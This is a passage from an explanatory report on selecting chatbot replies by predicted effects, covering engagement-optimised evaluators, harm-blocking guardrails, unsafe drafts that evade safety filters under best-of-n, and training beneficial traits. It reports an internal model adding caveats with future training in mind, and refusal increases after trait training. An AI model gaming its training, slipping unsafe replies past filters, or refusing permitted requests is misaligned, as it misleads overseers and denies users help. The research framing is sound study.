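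Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, used an evaluator to choose the subject lines of its notification emails. In *Let AI Entertain You*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe how the evaluator chose between the first words of a user's post and a line written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's lines were more informative but could sound like advertising. For one post about a petition, ChatGPT's line "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" drew only 56% as many clicks as the post's opening words.

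The researchers trained a small GPT-3 model as an evaluator, using about 50,000 pairs of lines, and it correctly predicted which line would get more clicks 67% of the time. Compared with using the rule for every email, always sending ChatGPT's line reduced user sessions by 2.8%, even with the better of two prompts. Letting the evaluator choose between the rule's line and ChatGPT's raised sessions by 1%. A fairly inaccurate evaluator was therefore enough to turn a loss into a small gain, partly because it could always choose the rule's line. Choosing among up to five ChatGPT lines raised the scores the evaluator gave to the chosen lines but brought no clear further gain with real users, although the researchers suspect that a technical difference in the test added noise.

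Nextdoor had an advantage over a personal chatbot because it could average each training label over many people. It sent each post to about 600 people on average and excluded posts with fewer than 300 sends from its training data. A chatbot sends its reply to the worried user only once, so the label would reflect a single person's response.

*Reward-Driven Interaction* (2025) reports that Baidu's voice assistant DuerOS, which handles hundreds of millions of utterances a day, uses predicted satisfaction to decide whether to answer directly or ask a clarifying question. This live choice between kinds of reply is similar to the choice between the comforting and the questioning draft. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) tested a language model that reorders property listings inside a chat assistant. In April and May 2026, the model increased the number of visits that users scheduled,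 but it added 4.2 seconds of delay and raised running costs by about 7%. A house visit is an effect outside the chat, though sellers want it as much as buyers do.

Meta has mostly used its evaluators in training. Han and colleagues drew four replies at a time, used the selected one to update the model, and combined the Love score with scores for helpfulness and safety. The version that gave the Love score the most weight received 28% more Love reactions in a live test, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also scored lower on helpfulness and began to say goodbye needlessly, because users often leave a Love reaction at the end of a conversation.

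*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team scored several replies to each real message by combining annotators' preferences with predictions of whether the user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. They picked the best reply to each message and trained the next model on the picks that passed a threshold. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released between August 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how many people engaged and 19.4% in how much they engaged.

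None of these companies reports whether its users were better off some weeks later. A supporter can fairly say that the same systems would run with a different label. Unlike the engagement labels, though, labels for benefit are not plentiful and do not come from behaviour the companies can observe.

### Paternalism and other objections

If the user asks for reassurance and the system holds a reassuring draft, sending a different one looks like overriding the user's wishes. Critics expect such an assistant to feel intrusive and moralising, and they fear that a company's idea of a good life will become everyone's. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that heavy-handed guidance can provoke people into resisting it. As safeguards, they propose that users choose the mode and the role, that the assistant briefly explain any pushback by referring to the user's own goals or the evidence, and that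 users be able to overrule it or leave the mode at any time. They concede that some paternalism would remain, because defaults and labels also steer people, and they want outsiders to be able to audit those choices.

Selection makes some of these safeguards harder to provide. A value model returns a number, so the system can't explain its choice unless the winning draft contains an explanation, though a prompted evaluator with a rubric could supply reasons. Best-of-n also normally hides the drafts it rejects, so users can't object to a choice they never learn about. But because the system already has those drafts, it could tell the worried user that a more reassuring answer exists and show it on request, whereas a retrained generator would have to write a new one.

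A related objection is that people disagree about what well-being is. If it consists of pleasant feelings, there is a good case for the comforting draft. If it consists of living by one's values or developing one's abilities, the questioning draft looks better. Anderson and colleagues say that their proposal does not depend on a single theory of well-being, only on the view that immediate satisfaction is an incomplete guide to it. Lehman and Ngo observe that people have always pursued good lives without an agreed theory. They add that people widely agree on many ingredients, such as close relationships and meaningful work, and that communities could adopt different measures. These replies are reasonable, but a best-of-n system has to rank the drafts, and when two ingredients favour different drafts, someone has to decide how much each one counts. Letting users name their own goals gives them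 part of that decision.

In their essay in The Gradient, Lehman and Ngo also warn that a measure that omits autonomy, for instance, could lead to systems that make people content by reducing their control over their lives. They therefore want many measures, regular revision and no measure serving as a direct target for optimisation. This is an argument against selection, because best-of-n makes its score a direct target. An operator could keep some measures out of the score and use them only to check the results, but the score would still be a target.

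The reply can also affect people outside the conversation, such as the partner in the example. Advice that satisfies the user could treat the partner unfairly, and follow-up surveys would not reveal this because they go only to users. Anderson and colleagues would treat harm to third parties as a constraint rather than as one more quantity to trade off. A selection system would then discard drafts that fail a check for such harm and rank the rest. The check would have to rely on the user's account of the partner, which may be one-sided.

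The last objection is privacy. Measuring long-term effects means contacting people about their regrets and linking the answers to intimate conversations, and a user simulator works better with a file of the person's past messages. Anderson and colleagues agree that the measurements are difficult and that follow-ups can be biased and sparse. They answer that participation should be voluntary and the data minimal, and that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can have long-term effects on people's lives that nobody audits. But if participation is voluntary, the people who answer a survey a month later may be those for whom things went well, and the evaluator would then learn mostly from them.

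## The case for using predictions of harm only to block a reply

An evaluator may be able to recognise a dangerous reply even when unable to tell which of two decent replies will serve a user better next month. The veto therefore uses predicted consequences only to withhold a reply or pass it to a person, and does not rank the acceptable drafts.

Suppose the generator writes a fourth draft for the worried user, advising them to unlock their partner's phone and read the messages. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the evaluator's error on each draft has a standard deviation of 1 on the scale used for benefit. If the questioning draft is truly 0.2 better than the comforting one, the evaluator ranks them correctly 56% of the time. If the phone draft is 3 worse than both, the evaluator ranks it below either one 98% of the time. Blocking has this advantage only when the harm is large and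 visible in the text. A reassuring reply that makes someone slightly more dependent on the chatbot may look much like a harmless one.

### Withholding an answer if bad headlines become likelier

An early forum post, *A trick for Safer GPT-N*, proposed a veto for a much larger danger. "GPT-N" is an imagined future language model, superhuman at predicting the next word of a text. The author wanted to use its knowledge of the world to check whether people should see its answers:

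1. The model writes an answer to a question, and nobody reads it.
2. The operator trains the model on that answer, as if it were a document already in circulation. The model's predictions now describe a world in which people have the answer.
3. The operator uses the model to estimate how likely a major newspaper is to print various headlines implying catastrophe in the 2040s.
4. If training on the answer has made those headlines likelier, the operator withholds it.

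This method needs no new algorithm, only a model that can learn from a single example and assign a probability to any text. It needs more computing because the operator has to check every answer against a collection of texts that indicate good or bad futures. Newspapers might not report a very fast disaster, so the author suggests adding forum posts, photographs of an intact New York and cryptographically signed messages.

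Step 4 withholds an answer if training on it raises the predicted probability of the headlines by any amount. Training on almost any text will shift the model's predictions slightly, so if harmless answers raise that probability as often as they lower it, the rule withholds half of them. A working version would need to set a minimum increase.

The post's main argument is that the check barely steers the future. The model still writes the most likely continuation, and the only selection is whether to show it, which carries "at most 1bit/question". A veto that blocks 5% of answers carries only about 0.29 bits, because its decision is usually predictable, while choosing one of sixteen drafts can carry four bits.

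The limit holds only if the system doesn't draw another draft after blocking one. If it redraws until a draft passes, the KL divergence of the replies it sends is log(1/q), where q is the share of drafts that pass. When 95% pass, the divergence is 0.05 nats, compared with at most 1.84 for best-of-16. When only 1% pass, it is 4.6 nats, which is above the maximum for best-of-100.

The author also concedes that selection pressure grows with the number of questions, especially when people base new questions on earlier refusals. Ten decisions about whether to block a reply can carry ten bits, as much as one choice among 1,024 drafts. A chatbot user who rephrases a request until the reassuring answer gets through is doing this kind of search. The author proposes using one of the first questions to ask the model how to ask more questions safely, which means relying on the model for the solution.

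### The Scientist AI guardrail

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) develop the idea into a fuller design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals or trying to please anyone. One use would be as a guardrail that checks another AI's outputs before they take effect.

The guardrail first works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, then estimates the probability that the proposed output violates at least one of them. It rejects the output if that probability is above a threshold. For example, the phone draft breaks the rule "do not encourage users to invade other people's privacy" on any reading. A draft that suggests questioning the partner's friends breaks it only on a strict reading, but the guardrail would include that reading if it is plausible. After a rejection,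 the system could fall back on a simpler AI with narrower powers or defer to a person.

Bengio and colleagues expect the full system to take time, so in the meantime they suggest fine-tuning existing language models to estimate risk and give short explanations, though they accept that these would not be perfectly reliable.

A follow-up by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gives the blocking rule a precise form. It compares the probability of a specified harm H if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer:

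increase in risk = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold),

where logit p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and a negative result counts as zero. The system withholds the answer if the increase is at least α. Because the rule compares two futures, it measures impact in the sense used here, although only for harm.

The logit makes the rule sensitive to changes in small risks. A rise from 2% to 3% scores 0.42, while a rise from 50% to 51% scores only 0.04. With α at 0.4, the system would block the first and allow the second, even though each adds one percentage point.

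The rule assumes that withholding a reply is the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues note that the threshold needs separate analysis where silence is risky. A user who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and receives no answer may be worse off than one who receives a mediocre answer. In such cases, the reply's predicted harm should be compared with that of whatever the system would do instead, such as connecting the user to a crisis service.

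Small permitted risks can also add up. Suppose each of 100 replies raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05, well below an α of 0.1. If the increases simply add, a risk of 0.1% grows to about 13%. A toy experiment in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) is consistent with this. With a rejection threshold of 0.1, an agent died often even under a "cheating" guardrail that was given the true probability of harm, while a low enough threshold brought deaths close to zero. The 2026 paper therefore sets a separate limit on the risk from a whole deployment and suggests dividing it among individual releases.

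The same paper argues that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that secretly steers events towards harm. The predictor's training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, and serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

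Bengio and colleagues give that number only to convey scale, and their theorem does not assume independence. The theorem also leaves out errors caused by limited data or computing, which are the more common worry with a chatbot. An evaluator that wrongly rates a certain kind of flattery as harmless will make the same error with every user who receives it. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI guardrail as one layer among several, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls.

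### Choosing the threshold

A veto can fail by blocking a harmless reply (a false alarm) or by letting a harmful one through (a miss). The table below shows the trade-off for 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. The figures are invented, but they assume a good evaluator whose risk estimates are well calibrated and are higher for a random harmful reply than for a random harmless one 92% of the time.

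| Block if predicted risk exceeds | Harmful replies blocked | Misses | False alarms | Share of blocked replies that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 5% |
| 7% | 50 | 50 | 225 | 18% |
| 36% | 16 | 84 | 13 | 55% |

The right row depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss causes a loss of M and a false alarm causes a loss of F, sending a reply with risk p has an expected loss of pM, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p)F. Blocking has the lower expected loss when p is above F / (F + M). The 1% threshold is right if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the 36% threshold is right if it is a little under twice as bad. A service might reasonably use the 1% threshold for advice about medication and the 36% threshold for advice about what to wear.

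Harmful replies are rare in this example, so even a good evaluator with a strict threshold will block more harmless replies than harmful ones. An evaluator only as accurate as Nextdoor's subject-line evaluator (67%) would have to block about 6,400 harmless replies to catch the same 84 harmful ones. The claim that blocking needs less accuracy than ranking holds for conspicuous harms but is little help with subtle ones.

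Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because an evaluator that never blocks anything judges 99% of these replies correctly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* that models with fairly high accuracy could still miss many of the risky cases.

Guardrails that predict consequences have been tested on AI agents, which take actions as well as writing text. In digital office-style tasks, a guardrail with the power to block raised the safety score of all four models tested, by 3 to 10 points out of 100. Task completion fell for three of them, by as much as 8 points, and the system used about six times as much text per task. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for one model and fell for the other three.

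When Zhao and colleagues offered the same kind of predictions as optional advice, the safety score on the digital tasks fell for two models and rose for two. This favours a binding veto over a warning. But when they reversed the content of the predictions for one model, its safety score rose from 85 to 90 while task completion fell from 82 to 14. An agent that gets little done has few chances to do harm, so a veto's safety score means little unless we also know how often it blocks harmless replies. A useful comparison would be a system that blocks the same number of replies at random.

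### Letting the evaluator reject every draft

Plain best-of-n returns a draft even when all of them are poor, and an ordinary reward model's scores have no natural zero to use as a cut-off. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) add a zero by letting labellers either choose one reply or reject them all.

In this model, the probability that a labeller chooses reply i is e^Rᵢ / (1 + Σ e^Rⱼ), where R is a reply's score and the 1 stands for rejecting everything. If two replies score 1 and −1, the labeller picks the first 67% of the time, the second 9% of the time and neither 24% of the time. A score above zero means that people are more likely to accept the reply than reject it. The standard can vary with the message, so a rough reply might be good enough for a request for a poem, while an equally rough reply to a factual question is not.

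Zero is still too low a threshold when there are many drafts. If 95% of drafts for a hard message score below zero, the best of sixteen still passes about 56% of the time, and it may be a bad draft that the evaluator has overrated. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold with the number of drafts, n. They collect scores on hard messages and choose the threshold τ so that F(τ)ⁿ = F(0), where F(s) is the share of single drafts scoring at or below s. The best of n drafts then has the same chance of passing as a single draft had at zero. In their experiment, the threshold was 0.26 for 4 drafts and 0.75 for 32.

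The system generates 16 drafts and stops if the best one passes. Otherwise it generates 16 more and applies the higher threshold to the best of all 32. If that draft also fails, the system can abstain or, in a customer-service setting, send the message to a person.

Rho and Lee tested this on film reviews, with a 270-million-parameter generator meant to continue each one positively. They used a sentiment classifier, with random noise added to its scores, in place of human labellers. Under plain best-of-n, false acceptances (unacceptable drafts that the evaluator rated acceptable) rose from 104 with one draft to 210 with 32. The guardrail reduced them by 70%, to 63.

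But false alarms rose sharply. Among 2,000 cases, the evaluator rejected 548 acceptable drafts, up from 74. The guardrail rejected 44% of all cases, and most of those rejections were mistaken. It still did better than blocking at random, since it removed 70% of the bad acceptances and only 32% of the good ones. However, a chat service could hardly send 44% of its messages to staff, and the worried user may not want a stranger reading theirs. The test also used the sentiment of film reviews, so it doesn't show how well people could label replies as acceptable by their later effects.

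### Unsafe replies that get past the veto

Many developers would want to use both functions, with a veto to remove harmful drafts and best-of-n to choose among the rest. The main objection is that the second step can undo the first. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses this combination, in which a safety filter discards drafts that score below a cut-off and a reward model picks the remaining draft with the highest reward score. The paper calls it safety hacking when the selected draft has passed the filter but is unsafe.

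No filter is perfect, so a few unsafe drafts survive. Whether that matters depends on how the reward model scores them. For some score t, let a be the chance that a single draft is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let b be the same chance for an unsafe draft. The probability of safety hacking with n drafts is then at least

(1 − a)ⁿ − (1 − a − b)ⁿ.

This is the chance that, among the drafts that pass the filter, at least one unsafe draft scores above t and no safe draft does, in which case the system sends an unsafe reply. Suppose 1% of drafts are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe draft. If t is the top safe score, a is 0 and b is 0.01, so the system sends an unsafe reply at least 63% of the time with 100 drafts and 99% with 500.

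Wachi and colleagues also prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as n grows if t can be raised with n so that the expected number of safe survivors scoring above t falls to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. This can happen even if both evaluators are very accurate on average, because best-of-n depends on the few highest scores. If a share ε of drafts are unsafe survivors that outscore all the safe ones, about 3/ε drafts are enough for a 95% chance of sending one.

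In their toy example, 39% of drafts are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The reward model's errors are five times as widely spread on the unsafe drafts that pass as on the safe ones. As the number of drafts, n, rises from 1 to 8,192, the unsafe share of sent replies rises from 2.3% to 99.96%, and the average true reward falls from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the drafts that pass keeps the unsafe share near its starting level.

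With real language models the effect was much smaller. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, drew 256 replies to each from a 7-billion-parameter model and filtered them with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. A separate classifier judged which of the replies that passed were unsafe. When a reward model called Beaver ranked the replies that passed, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one reply per prompt to 13.4% with 256. With another reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. Both reward models worked from the same replies and the same filter, so the difference came from how they ranked the replies.

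The objection therefore holds only in some cases, and adding best-of-n to a veto can even improve safety. But there is some reason to expect the objection to hold when the reward model measures approval. Flattering replies tend to please people, and a filter built to catch obvious danger would miss the harm they do, so the harmful drafts that pass the filter would be among the highest scorers. An operator could check for this before launch by having people label the top-scoring drafts that pass the filter for harm, at several values of n.

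Wachi and colleagues study a remedy called constrained pessimistic sampling, which makes a weighted random choice among the surviving drafts instead of picking the one with the highest score. The system clips extreme reward scores to a fixed range and gives each draft a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. It sets λ so that the weights average 1, and a larger β makes them more equal. No weight can exceed 1 plus the clipping range divided by β. With a range of 4 and a β of 1, a draft is at most five times as likely to be chosen as it would be if all survivors had equal weight, however large n is. If 2.5% of survivors are unsafe, the system sends an unsafe one at most 12.5% of the time.

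The lottery can't identify the unsafe survivors, and it loses some of the benefit of a good reward model. With Skywork and 256 drafts, its unsafe share was 8.7%, compared with 6.8% for best-of-n. But it limits the damage when a reward model favours the wrong survivors.

A strict veto avoids the problem because it doesn't rank drafts. The system sends the first draft that passes the filter, so the unsafe share stays at whatever the filter lets through, about 9% on those adversarial prompts. But the system also gives up any benefit from choosing the better drafts among those that pass. If fourteen of every sixteen drafts for the worried user are comforting and the filter predicts no harm from them, the user will usually get a comforting reply.

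## The case for training good conduct into the model instead

Neither a veto nor best-of-n changes what the generator tends to write. If most drafts for the worried user are comforting, the developer could instead train the generator to write better ones, so that a single draft is usually good enough to send. Anderson and colleagues also want to change training, but they would judge it partly by how users fare weeks later. The third position is that the generator should care about the user's lasting interests, and that developers should grade it on conduct visible in the reply, such as being honest, admitting uncertainty and respecting the user's choices.

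### Grading the reply instead of its consequences

In the running example, the comforting draft treats daily messages as proof that all is well, and the blunt draft treats four months of evasion as proof that it isn't. The user's message supports neither conclusion, so a grader can mark both drafts down for overclaiming without knowing what the partner is thinking or how the user will feel in a month. Training might also produce a reply that offers some honest reassurance. It could say that the daily messages are a good sign, that the changes of subject are a reason to ask again, and that nobody can tell from a description whether all is well.

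An impact evaluator can use a similar rubric, but it rewards a behaviour because researchers expect that behaviour to lead to better outcomes. Under the third position, honesty counts for its own sake. Similarly, a doctor who accurately explains the risks of an operation has acted well even if the patient goes ahead and regrets it. The drawback is that the grades would not show when a model behaves impeccably but its users end up no better off.

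Predicting a reply's effect on the user is also difficult in practice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that an assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what they will do with the answer. This missing information makes a forecast of the user's next month less reliable, and has less effect on a judgement about whether a reply is honest.

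### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, and the company revised it in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The revised version's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves.

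*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to users' later interests. OpenAI does not want a model that optimises for immediate approval, but it also warns against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think again. It can point out, for example, that the user may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

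This is a fairly direct objection to selecting for impact without telling the user. An evaluator that passes over the comforting draft because the user would probably prefer the questioning one in a month acts on a forecast the user never sees. A model that follows the Spec would put the concern into the reply, where the user can reject it. Still, the model has to predict what the user might regret before it can mention it, so the Spec moves some of the forecasting into the generator rather than eliminating it.

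OpenAI also limits how far its models should pursue good outcomes. It describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously, because it does not want to decide broad moral questions for everyone. It does commit to optimising replies for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or for time in the app that doesn't benefit the user.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, is more explicit about the user's future. Claude is meant to consider how the user's life will go in the long run as well as what they want at the moment. Mowshowitz contrasts the rules for action in OpenAI's Spec with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks OpenAI was wrong to cut back passages about loving humanity and being curious as if they were matters of style. Mowshowitz also complains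 that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, such as the worried user's message.

### OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits

Researchers had found that training a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good conduct spreads in the same way.

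They first defined fifteen traits. Truthfulness, for instance, means keeping to the strongest claim the evidence supports, and "power-asymmetry awareness" means noticing when one party is weaker and protecting that person's safety and ability to choose. They combined the traits with twelve domains, including health, law, education and creative writing. A language model received a description of one trait and one domain and wrote a realistic conversation in which neither ordinary helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be enough. Each conversation came with its own rubric.

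In one conversation, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric and Crohn's disease and can't find a study the assistant cited earlier. The rubric requires the assistant to retract the claim clearly, invent no new citations, distinguish evidence on Crohn's from evidence on ulcerative colitis, and offer only claims the user can check. None of this involves predicting what the user will do. One of the fifteen traits, "option-preserving patience", concerns delayed effects, but a rubric can only reward a reply for considering them, because nobody waits to see whether the reply was right about them.

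The researchers then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. The first received OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement learning tasks. For the second, they replaced 5% of that mix with the trait conversations and rewarded replies that met the rubrics. On new conversations covering seven of the traits, the first model scored an average of 0.406 and the second 0.607. The second model scored higher on all seven traits, but stayed below 0.5 on corrigibility (accepting correction and oversight) and on openness about assumptions and uncertainty.

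The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 further evaluations, which other teams or earlier projects had built on subjects such as deception, cheating on programming tasks and medical advice. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 regressions were statistically significant. The model did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used data from real traffic, but the average gain on those 16 was only 3.6 points, which may be a better guide to what ordinary users would notice.

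The results closest to the concerns about chatbot users were these:

| Measure | Standard training | With 5% trait conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-health assistance, first test | 0.385 | 0.479 |
| Mental-health assistance, second test | 0.463 | 0.519 |
| Avoiding problematic emotional reliance | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| Refusals across the alignment tests | 13.2% | 23.9% |
| Refusals in everyday chat | 1.5% | 2.7% |

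In one example, a user who was about to stop taking a benzodiazepine while alone at home asked only for calming films. The standard model listed five and suggested checking in with someone if things became difficult. The trait-trained model warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, urged the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist about tapering off, and then suggested films.

To find out whether the conversations or the rubrics had caused the improvements, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model trained with rubric rewards had improved significantly on seven. The choice of reward mattered, much as it did when Chai compared evaluators on live users.

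Refusals account for only part of the gains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases in which neither model refused, the trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. But refusals on the emotional reliance test rose from 7% to 40%. A lonely user who is refused may turn to a friend or may feel rejected, and the test does not measure which happens. The whole experiment has the same limit, because the researchers measured how models behaved and did not follow any users to see whether they became healthier, better informed or less dependent.

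### Training only on health conversations

In a second version of the experiment, all the trait conversations were about health and again made up 5% of the training mix. The researchers tested the model on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It did better than the standard model on 17 of them, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 points higher. Fourteen improvements and one regression were significant. On a test of cheating in impossible programming tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400 against the standard model's 0.136. In a reverse experiment with no health or science conversations, the model still improved on health and mental-health tests.

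Whether good conduct carries over to new situations matters because no developer can write a rubric for every one. If honesty learned in medical conversations carries over to programming, it may also carry over to advice about an evasive partner. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their tests may be less independent of the training than they look, since a test for deception and a rubric for truthfulness could both depend on one underlying tendency to be honest. They regard that shared tendency as part of their hypothesis. Even if they are right, traits less related to honesty, such as judging when someone needs an opinion more than another question, may not carry over as easily.

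### Selection and training as engineering choices

For a busy service, training takes less computing than best-of-16, which writes fifteen extra drafts for every message. If a training run took as much computing as writing 1.5 billion replies (an invented figure), training would use less computing overall after 100 million messages. In OpenAI's experiment, the two runs used equal computing because the trait conversations replaced other training data, but the conversations and rubrics still took work to produce.

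Selection is easier to inspect and undo than training. An operator can log every draft and score, see which drafts the evaluator rejected, and replace the evaluator quickly. Training spreads the grader's preferences across the generator's weights, so changing one preference requires another training run and another round of tests.

Trained conduct may also be harder to override. When Jagadeesh and colleagues instructed both models to act as a source of bad medical guidance, the standard model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally to an instruction to be careful and helpful. The trait-trained model's resistance is welcome if the developer chose the right traits, but it could also make a mistake harder to correct, and the researchers warn against locking in unwanted behaviour.

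Training can also move further from the replies the generator already favours. With the penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal result of reinforcement learning multiplies each reply's probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose 3% of the generator's drafts are well judged, and the grader scores those 1 and the rest 0. With β at 0.2, the well-judged drafts become 148 times as likely relative to the rest, and their share rises to 82%. Best-of-16 with a perfect evaluator would send a well-judged reply only 39% of the time. Training also carries over from one message to another, as the health experiment showed, whereas best-of-n starts afresh each time. But reinforcement learning cannot reward a reply that the generator never produces, so very rare replies may need human demonstrations first.

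Training and selection put different people in control. With training, the developer sets the objective. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Companies that build on the model, and their users, can change its default behaviour through instructions but cannot override the hard rules. Selection requires only the ability to draw several drafts and score them, so a hospital or a charity could add an evaluator to a model it rents, and so could a company that wants to keep lonely people chatting.

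### Training on selected replies

A developer can combine the methods by training the generator on the drafts an evaluator picks, as Meta did with Llama 2 and later with its chatbot characters. The trained model then writes only one draft per reply, with the usual computation and speed. The evaluator can be slow because no user is waiting for it. It could simulate each conversation many times, or therapists could review its picks before the developer trains on them.

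If the imitation is perfect, the retrained generator writes in one draft what best-of-n would have chosen. With sixteen drafts per message and an evaluator that always recognises a well-judged reply, the share of such replies would rise from 3% to 39% after one round. A second round would raise it to 99.96%, the same as choosing the best of 256 drafts from the original generator.

The same arithmetic applies to the evaluator's mistakes. If 3% of drafts flatter the user in a way that the evaluator always scores highest, two rounds will make nearly every reply flattering. Therapists who review a sample of the picks might catch this after the first round, when 39% of them are flattering.

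Training a model on the replies an evaluator picks also makes that evaluator less useful for checking live replies, because the model has learned to produce replies that the evaluator rates highly. A developer who still wants to veto live replies would do better to train a separate evaluator on different labels.

### The reply from supporters of external evaluators

Supporters of external evaluators can answer that over-optimisation is possible with training as well as selection. Someone still has to score the replies, and reinforcement learning pushes the generator towards whatever earns a high score, including replies the grader overrates by mistake. With best-of-n, though, an auditor can read the rejected drafts, while a trained generator may stop producing the alternatives.

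OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with its Model Spec, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. It has also reported that, during reinforcement learning, an internal model sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models, and in some cases added warnings or disclosures with training in mind. This complicates a method that rewards stated uncertainty, because a grader who sees only the reply cannot tell whether the model added a caveat to inform the user or to get a higher score.

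Defenders of training can point out that most of the evidence for the trait-trained model came from evaluations with different formats and graders, so it had not merely learned to satisfy one rubric. Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether a second model could still detect misconduct by reading the trained model's written reasoning. The second model's score, which combined catching misconduct and avoiding false alarms, rose from 0.740 to 0.907 on a test for scheming and did not fall on two other tests. A developer can recover some of the visibility that selection offers by keeping the earlier model and comparing both models' replies to the same messages. But someone has to decide to make that comparison, whereas a best-of-n system produces alternatives every time it answers.

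## How much an evaluator can know about a reply's effect

A best-of-n system generates several drafts for each answer, but this helps the user only if the evaluator can tell which draft will do the most good. The evidence on whether it can looks mixed, partly because researchers measure different things and call them all "impact".

### Impact as a difference between two futures

Let x be the user's message, y a draft reply and y₀ a baseline reply. The impact of y is

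I(y) = E[W | x, y] − E[W | x, y₀],

where W measures the user's state at a stated later time and E is the average over everything that might happen in between. Suppose 60% of people like the worried user would settle the question with their partner within a month of reading the questioning draft, and 45% would do so after reading the comforting one (invented figures). Compared with the comforting draft, the questioning draft has an impact of 15 percentage points. Compared with a talk with a sensible friend, after which 70% would settle it, the same draft has an impact of −10 points.

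A designer therefore has to choose the baseline, the time, the measure and whose welfare counts before an evaluator can predict a reply's effect. The baseline cancels out in best-of-n, which only compares drafts with one another, but it matters for a veto, which compares sending a reply with withholding it. The time matters because the comforting draft may help the user that evening but leave them worse off in the summer. The measure determines whether a reply that leaves someone sadder but better informed counts as an improvement. If the partner's welfare counts too, advice to search the partner's phone is bad even when it reassures the user.

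The evaluator has little information about what determines W, because it has only what the user has chosen to tell the chatbot. It also has no access to later conversations, although a later reply could undo the effect of the current one.

The user receives only one of the draft replies, so a follow-up survey can record what happened after that reply but not what would have happened after another. Researchers address this by randomly assigning many people to different replies and comparing the average outcomes. This gives the average effect for a group, which may differ a lot from the effect on any one member.

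### Recognising good and bad conduct in the text

People use "impact" to mean the conduct visible in a reply, the user's rating at the time, or the user's later state. Only the last fits the definition above. Conduct is the easiest of the three for an evaluator to assess, because all the evidence is in the conversation.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested the conduct of ten current models. They assembled 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, each for one behaviour a model might show in a conversation. Of these behaviours, 460 were beneficial and 349 harmful. For each metric they generated three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. A language model played the user for up to six turns and tried to draw out a failure. An evaluator, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the transcript and decided whether the behaviour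 had occurred. Across 48,540 conversations, the models showed the beneficial behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful ones 53.1% of the time.

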